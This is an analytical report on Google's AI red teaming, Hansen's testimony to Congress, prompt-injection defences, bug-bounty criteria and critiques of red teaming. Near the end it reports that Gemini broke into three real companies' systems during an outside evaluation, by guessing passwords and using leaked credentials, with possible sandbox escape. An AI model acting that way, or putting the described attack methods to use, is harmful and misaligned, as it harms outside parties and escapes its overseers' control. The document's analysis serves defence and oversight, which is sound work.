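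The same problem could affect Google's own measurements. If one system writes both the training attacks and the test attacks, Gemini may get better at resisting that system without improving as much against a human with a new idea. Gavish's team tests its defences on examples it kept out of training, which stops simple memorisation from inflating the results, but those examples come from the same process as the training examples. Human red teamers and outside researchers provide a more independent check.

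### Why a low success rate may not be enough

Suppose that hardening and the other defences reduced an attacker's chance of success to 2% per attempt. This is a hypothetical figure. If each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.02)ⁿ.

If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, an attacker who sends the email to 100 people has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of succeeding against at least one of them. The chance is already better than even at 35 attempts.

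Real attempts are rarely independent. If an email fails because Gemini recognises a phrase in it, sending it again may achieve nothing. But an attacker who learns from each failure can have a higher chance of success than the formula gives. Defenders can also notice repeated failures, so it matters how many attempts an attacker can make before Google blocks the account.

If a further layer of defence stopped nine in ten of the attacks that got through, the success rate would fall to 0.2%, and an attacker making 100 attempts would have about an 18% chance of succeeding at least once. The attacker would need roughly 1,000 attempts to get back to the original odds. But this assumes that the layers fail for different reasons. Grzelak and colleagues warn that when one AI model checks another's output, an attacker may be able to pass a hostile instruction through the model being checked to the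 one checking it.

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so Grzelak and colleagues say that a few good results provide less assurance than they would for ordinary software. An attack that works 2% of the time will fail ten times in a row about 82% of the time. Even after guessing the wording of a single attack email, a tester would need about 150 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it work once.

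### Is prompt injection like SQL injection?

Under SAIF's first element, Hansen compared prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which an intruder types database commands into a web form. If the website inserts that text into its own command without safeguards, the database may run the intruder's commands and reveal or change its records. Hansen told Congress that organisations can adapt existing protections, such as cleaning up and limiting input, to "help better defend" against prompt injection.

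Nine days earlier, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had warned against this comparison. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C calls it dangerous because SQL injection has a proper fix. With a parameterised query, the developer keeps the command separate from the visitor's text, so the database never treats that text as an instruction. A language model can't separate them this way because it receives all its input as one run of text. Training a model to prioritise instructions, or marking some text as data, may make attacks harder, but these methods try to impose a distinction that the model itself doesn't have.

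David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, thinks prompt injection may never be fully fixed. He fears a repeat of the years around 2010, when SQL injection peaked because so many websites had been built without protection against it. The agency has changed its emphasis. According to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025), the NCSC had suggested two years earlier that prompt injection might become the "SQL injection of the future".

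David C advises organisations to assume that an attacker will sometimes succeed and to limit what the model can then do. When a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to those that person ought to have. In the invented example, Gemini would be unable to search the mailbox for security codes while reading a stranger's email. He also recommends monitoring failed attempts to use tools, which may be a sign that someone is refining an attack. If an organisation can't accept the remaining risk, he says, the task may be a poor use for a language model.

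Podjarny had put much the same objection to Hansen on the podcast, suggesting that prompt injection was closer to phishing than to SQL injection and would never go away. Hansen called this "a logical way of thinking about it" and said he thought roughly the same. He recommended defence in depth. Developers should train models to resist attacks as well as they can, he said, but never rely on training alone, just as a website can check a form in the visitor's browser for convenience but can't rely on that check. They also need checks before and after the model, above all on the action it is about to take, because "that's where the risk occurs".

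Hansen gave Congress a similar answer in the part of his statement on Gemini, where he called for model hardening, input and output checks, and limits on the wider system. This makes his SQL comparison less naive than it looks on its own. The comparison is still a poor guide for a company that reads nothing else, because cleaning up input is the part of the SQL defence that carries over least reliably. David C points out that there are endless ways to rephrase a hostile instruction.

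Díaz and other Google specialists accept his main premise, writing that current language models do not rigorously separate instructions from untrusted material. They combine model training with a "policy engine", a set of fixed rules outside the model that can block an action even when an attacker has manipulated the model. For example, the rules might block any purchase over $500 and require the user to confirm one between $100 and $500.

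The remaining disagreement is about how much to rely on each kind of defence. David C wants designers to concentrate on fixed limits, while Hansen told Podjarny that he was still excited about what training could achieve. Díaz and colleagues explain why fixed limits are not enough for Google. An agent that reads a document and then sends an email may be doing what its user wanted, or it may be stealing the contents, and a simple rule can't easily separate the two cases. Blocking every such email would be safer but would make the agent much less useful.

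## What does Hansen ask of other companies and governments, and is his case sound?

Hansen makes different parts of his case for industry-wide testing in the July 2023 interview, a blog post that October and his testimony to Congress. His overall argument is roughly that attackers will target AI systems wherever organisations use them, so every organisation needs to prepare. Because no company finds all of its own weaknesses, and much of what one company learns will help others, he concludes that companies should share their findings and build common standards and tools, so that a firm without Google's resources can still reach a decent level of security.

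The claim that everyone will face attacks is easy to accept, but much of the evidence in the House Committee on Homeland Security's record of the December 2025 hearing is about attackers using AI rather than targeting it. Michael Coates, a cybersecurity investor who testified alongside Hansen, said AI was cutting the time, cost and skill that hacking requires, so small businesses would face full-scale assaults too. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic uncovered, hackers used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, which didn't need to be using AI themselves, and got into a handful.

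This is a good argument for better security everywhere, but a weaker one for AI red teaming at every organisation. Hansen wrote that the "vast majority" of successful attacks, with or without AI, exploit old systems. A company with unpatched servers should probably fix those before it simulates an attack on its chatbot, though one whose AI agent reads strangers' emails and can send replies has more reason to test it soon.

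Hansen's best example of a lesson that spread is Google's response to a 2009 break-in by Chinese hackers. He told the committee that the hackers had attacked 25 companies, that Google spoke openly about the attack, and that modern security architecture grew out of the rebuilding that followed. He was referring to "zero trust" architecture, in which a network does not treat a user or device as safe merely because it is already inside.

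Some lessons about AI may not apply as well from one organization to another. Hansen pointed out that risks differ by industry: a credit card company watches for unusual transactions, while a hospital watches for a dangerous heartbeat. If Google's testers discover that Gemini follows instructions in hidden text, a fix can protect every customer at once. But someone who understands a particular hospital has to work out which actions by an AI agent would endanger its patients, because Google's testers can't know that.

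### How he wants companies to share

Besides Google's published advice on red teaming, Hansen named three ways to spread what companies learn, including the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and MLCommons. CoSAI publishes open methods and tools, and its work covers securing the software supply chain, preparing defenders, governing AI risk and designing secure agents. MLCommons, an industry association, develops safety benchmarks, and Google has given it expertise and money for a testing platform. Every model gets the same questions in a benchmark, so buyers can compare the results. A red team is more likely to find a problem that nobody had thought to include in the benchmark, but its findings are harder to compare.

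The third route is the Information Sharing and Analysis Centers, through which companies in one sector, such as energy or health care, warn each other about threats. Hansen mentioned them when Representative Shri Thanedar asked about renewing the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The act gives companies legal protection when they share such warnings, and it was due to expire the following month. Hansen said Google was "very supportive" of renewal and also wanted more sharing within sectors. This was his clearest request to lawmakers, and it concerned threat information in general.

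Some existing channels for sharing information reach few organizations. Sandra Joyce spoke for Google at the June 2026 hearing (Joyce, 2026, *Testimony of Sandra Joyce*). At the same hearing, Chris Meserole described the private channel that his Frontier Model Forum runs for information about AI threats and vulnerabilities. The forum's six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so a regional hospital benefits only if one of them passes on what it learns.

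Google also has a commercial interest in common standards. When asked why the United States should coordinate with its allies on AI guidance, Hansen recalled that grain trains leaving Ukraine had to stop at the Polish border because the Soviet-era tracks had a different gauge. He wanted American technology to be "the railroad gauge of the 21st Century". SAIF began as Google's framework, and Hansen said CoSAI helps advance it. A company that adopts the advice also adopts Google's way of dividing up the problem, though that doesn't make the advice bad.

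### What the bug bounty pays for

In October 2023 Google began paying outsiders to find some of the weaknesses its red team looks for. In *Acting on our commitment to safe and secure AI*, Richardson and Hansen (2023) announced that the company's bug bounty would cover attacks specific to generative AI. They argued that outside researchers, rather than manufacturers, discover some of the biggest vulnerabilities. Google and other AI companies had promised the White House that summer to encourage such work, and in August they had supported a public event at DEF CON where thousands of people attacked AI models.

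The bounty's criteria follow the AI Red Team's list of attacks, with backdoors and data poisoning combined. Google (2023) set them out as follows:

| Type of attack | Eligible for a reward | Not eligible |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt attacks | Hidden instructions that change a victim's account or assets; injections into tools whose answers directly affect other users; extraction of a product's initial instructions if they contain sensitive information | Making a product give false or forbidden answers in your own session |
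| Training data extraction | Recovering sensitive, non-public material | Recovering public or harmless material |
| Backdoors and data poisoning | Attacks on a model whose output changes a victim's account or data | Attacks without that effect |
| Adversarial examples | Reliably fooling a security control in a way an attacker could exploit | Errors with no plausible route to harm |
| Model theft | Extracting the exact design or weights (the learned numbers) of a confidential model | Approximate copies, or copies of models that aren't confidential |

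The reward depended on how severe the attack was and which product it affected. Google refused to pay for problems it already knew about, or for harmful uses of AI that other tools already made possible.

These rules keep reports useful by giving researchers a reason to demonstrate real harm to someone else, but they also leave a lot out. Richardson and Hansen named unfair bias and invented facts among the new concerns that generative AI raises, yet the bounty sent reports of false answers to a separate channel and paid nothing for them. It would also have paid nothing to a researcher who copied a model by asking it thousands of questions, because the copy would not have the original's exact weights. Google has since complained loudly about that kind of copying.

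### Voluntary standards or rules?

In the 2023 interview with Venables, Hansen said that developing and deploying the most capable AI models would require "significant care — including potential new regulatory requirements". He welcomed the work of the US and UK governments, the European Union and the G7. He also called for more work on safety standards and evaluations, but did not ask for any particular rule.

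In December 2025, Representative Seth Magaziner asked Hansen what regulation would ensure that commercial AI products had adequate guardrails, and suggested that the country should set a baseline. Hansen replied that Google had released SAIF and its second version, and that CoSAI was helping to set standards and giving away working implementations. Magaziner was almost out of time and didn't follow up, so the exchange doesn't show whether Hansen would oppose a legal baseline.

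His answer still didn't address Magaziner's question, which was how to make sure that every company secures its AI, including the careless ones. SAIF can help companies that want to do so. Hansen hints at one reason for preferring voluntary standards in his written statement, where he says that good security engineering "goes well beyond checklists and compliance requirements". That is true, but a legal minimum needn't stop anyone from doing more. Lawmakers had no ready alternative, either. Axios' *Congress wakes up to AI cyber threat* (2025) reported that members of both parties were still working out how to regulate AI threats.

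Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, made more concrete requests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tests Anthropic's models before release under voluntary agreements. Graham wanted Congress to write this testing into law and expand it, and in a written reply after the hearing he asked Congress to permanently authorise and fund the centre. In his written statement, he also supported transparency standards under which the largest developers would disclose their test procedures and results.

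The two men differ less than they seem to. Graham called the voluntary agreement an example for others to follow and didn't ask Congress to make testing compulsory. He also had a different kind of test in mind. His team and the government's testers mainly look for what a model could help an attacker do, such as break into a power company, while Google's AI Red Team looks for what an attacker could do to a model or the product around it. Neither test can replace the other, because a model that is bad at hacking might still leak its user's emails.

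Graham nonetheless gave Congress a testing proposal. In his opening remarks and written statement, Hansen described red teaming as something Google does and other organisations can do, but he asked Congress for nothing on the subject. He didn't mention it in his answers to members.

Google's next testimony to the committee didn't change its position on regulation. Sandra Joyce, who runs the company's threat intelligence group, submitted a written statement on 4 June 2026 that requests no regulation and doesn't mention SAIF, CoSAI or AI red teaming. She does recommend that companies attack their own networks, using AI agents to map routes through them as an intruder would. Companies could then learn whether an outsider could reach a sensitive system, and fix the most dangerous flaws first. Joyce keeps Hansen's general idea but applies it mainly to ordinary networks, with AI as the attacker.

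### Can red teaming show that a system is safe?

In the Carnegie Mellon University paper *Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) examined six public cases and 104 research papers. They found no agreement on what red teaming is, who should do it or what to report. Developers published examples of the harmful behaviour in only half of the cases, and none gave the full cost. Some testers who were short of time kept trying the kind of attack that worked easily and neglected other risks.

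None of the six exercises led a developer to withhold its model. The developers may have fixed what they found and had no reason to cancel a release, but they often said too little about their fixes for outsiders to tell. Feffer and colleagues also worry about conflicts of interest. An internal team may never recommend blocking its employer's product, while an outside team might recommend it but usually lacks the power to enforce it.

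The paper does not judge Google's AI Red Team, which is not among its six cases. One case is Gopher, a language model from DeepMind, and much of the testing concerned offensive or dangerous answers rather than break-ins. In every case, red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Feffer and colleagues object mainly to companies and officials who present red teaming as an answer to every risk.

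In a later critique, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue that the practice is too narrow because testers concentrate on flaws in models and neglect the people, organisations and software around them. They want red teams involved from the moment someone proposes a system, when the team can still ask whether the problem needs AI. They also want companies to track and fix each problem that red teams find, then check that the fix hasn't caused new ones. Without that follow-up, they write, red teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise".

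Google does fairly well by this standard. Its definition of red teaming covers a whole attack, and its staff reproduce, fix and retest prompt injections. The automated attacks on Gemini are closer to what Majumdar and colleagues criticize. Google has also said little publicly about red teamers challenging a product before anyone builds it.

Practitioners share some of these doubts. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), which draws on Microsoft's own operations, acknowledges "a healthy dose of skepticism" about how well current AI red teaming works.

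In 2023, Fabian and Crisp called red teaming only one tool among several. This answers the charge that their report presents it as a cure-all, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that red teaming will be "decisive". The objection about disclosure still stands, because a company can use several tools without telling outsiders what any of them found.

Hansen's advice is hard to turn into law because there is no agreed method for red teaming. If Congress simply required AI companies to do it, they could comply with anything from a six-month simulated break-in to an afternoon of rude prompts. Lawmakers could instead require companies to report what they did. Feffer and colleagues offer a list of questions that would suit such a rule: which version of the model the team tested, what resources it had, who can read the findings and who is responsible for the fixes. They also want companies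 to name the significant risks they knowingly left untested. Graham's transparency proposal is a step toward such a rule, but Hansen's testimony contains nothing like it.

### Letting outsiders test

A company that tests itself decides what to look for and what to publish. Google does publish some unflattering results. Its cloud vulnerability researchers found previously unknown weaknesses in Vertex AI, its platform for building AI applications, and Google described the work after fixing them. Readers still can't know what other researchers at Google found and didn't write about.

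Outside testers can reduce this problem. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) states that Google doesn't "rely on internal testing alone" and describes a new arrangement with partners including Singapore's AI Safety Institute and MLCommons. Previously, either the outside tester had to show Google the test questions or Google had to hand over the model. The pilot runs the questions on a Gemini model inside a sealed computing environment. Google can't see the questions, the testers can't see the model's weights, and cryptographic checks confirm that both stay private.

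Keeping the benchmark confidential stops Google from preparing Gemini for it, which is a real improvement. But the benchmark is still a fixed set of questions, and Google DeepMind's work on prompt injection showed that defences can fail badly once an attacker adapts. The partners are also not fully independent of Google, which has helped pay for MLCommons' testing platform.

*Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) introduced Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance in July. The alliance works with universities, researchers and regional experts to identify new risks and improve testing. Regional experts could be especially useful because most testing takes place only in English, as Majumdar and colleagues note. Google's bounty has the advantage of being open to anyone who finds an eligible flaw, while Microsoft's partners can look into problems outside a list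 of eligible flaws, but neither scheme makes the company answerable to its testers.

### When a test reaches real companies

Outside testing can also go wrong. On 18 September 2026 Google confirmed that Gemini had broken into three companies' systems in May, during a cybersecurity evaluation run by an outside firm, Irregular. Sabin (2026) reported in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Gemini was supposed to retrieve information from a fictional company in a "capture the flag" exercise, but the company had the same name as a real one. Gemini got into one company's systems by guessing passwords and into the other two with login details it found in a public repository.

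Reports disagree about whether Gemini escaped its sandbox. Kitson (2026), in *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies*, a reprint of a Cybersecurity Dive report, says Gemini bypassed the test's safeguards. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says internet access was "unintentionally made available", which suggests that Gemini did not have to break out. Heather Adkins, a vice president of security engineering at Google, said Gemini mistook the websites for part of the test and stopped in all three cases.

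Unlike the AI Red Team's exercises, this was a test of Gemini's ability to attack others. Neither Sabin nor Kitson connects the incidents with that team or with Hansen. The incidents still matter for his advice because he wants many more organisations to run tests, including some with far less experience than Google or Irregular. A realistic attack needs limits that hold when somebody makes a mistake, such as a network that blocks every address outside the exercise.

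Such limits make tests safer but less realistic. OpenAI, whose models were involved in similar incidents, says the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given its test agents internet access so that they could find their own tools, as a real attacker would.

The incidents also complicate Hansen's argument that shared tools raise everyone's baseline, because companies that rely on the same tester are all exposed to its mistakes. Irregular was also testing models for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and the same flaws in its test environment led to break-ins by all four companies' models. A source told Axios that the AI companies and Irregular hadn't fully agreed on procedures and safeguards.

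Google told the three affected companies about the break-ins, but the public learned of them from The Wall Street Journal. *TechSpot's Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) said in its headline that Google had kept them quiet "for months". Irregular says it notified the AI companies in late July, which would mean Google had known for at least seven weeks when the Journal published its story. *Semafor's Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported on the other three AI companies' incidents on 7 August. Google confirmed its own six weeks later, on the day of the Journal's story.
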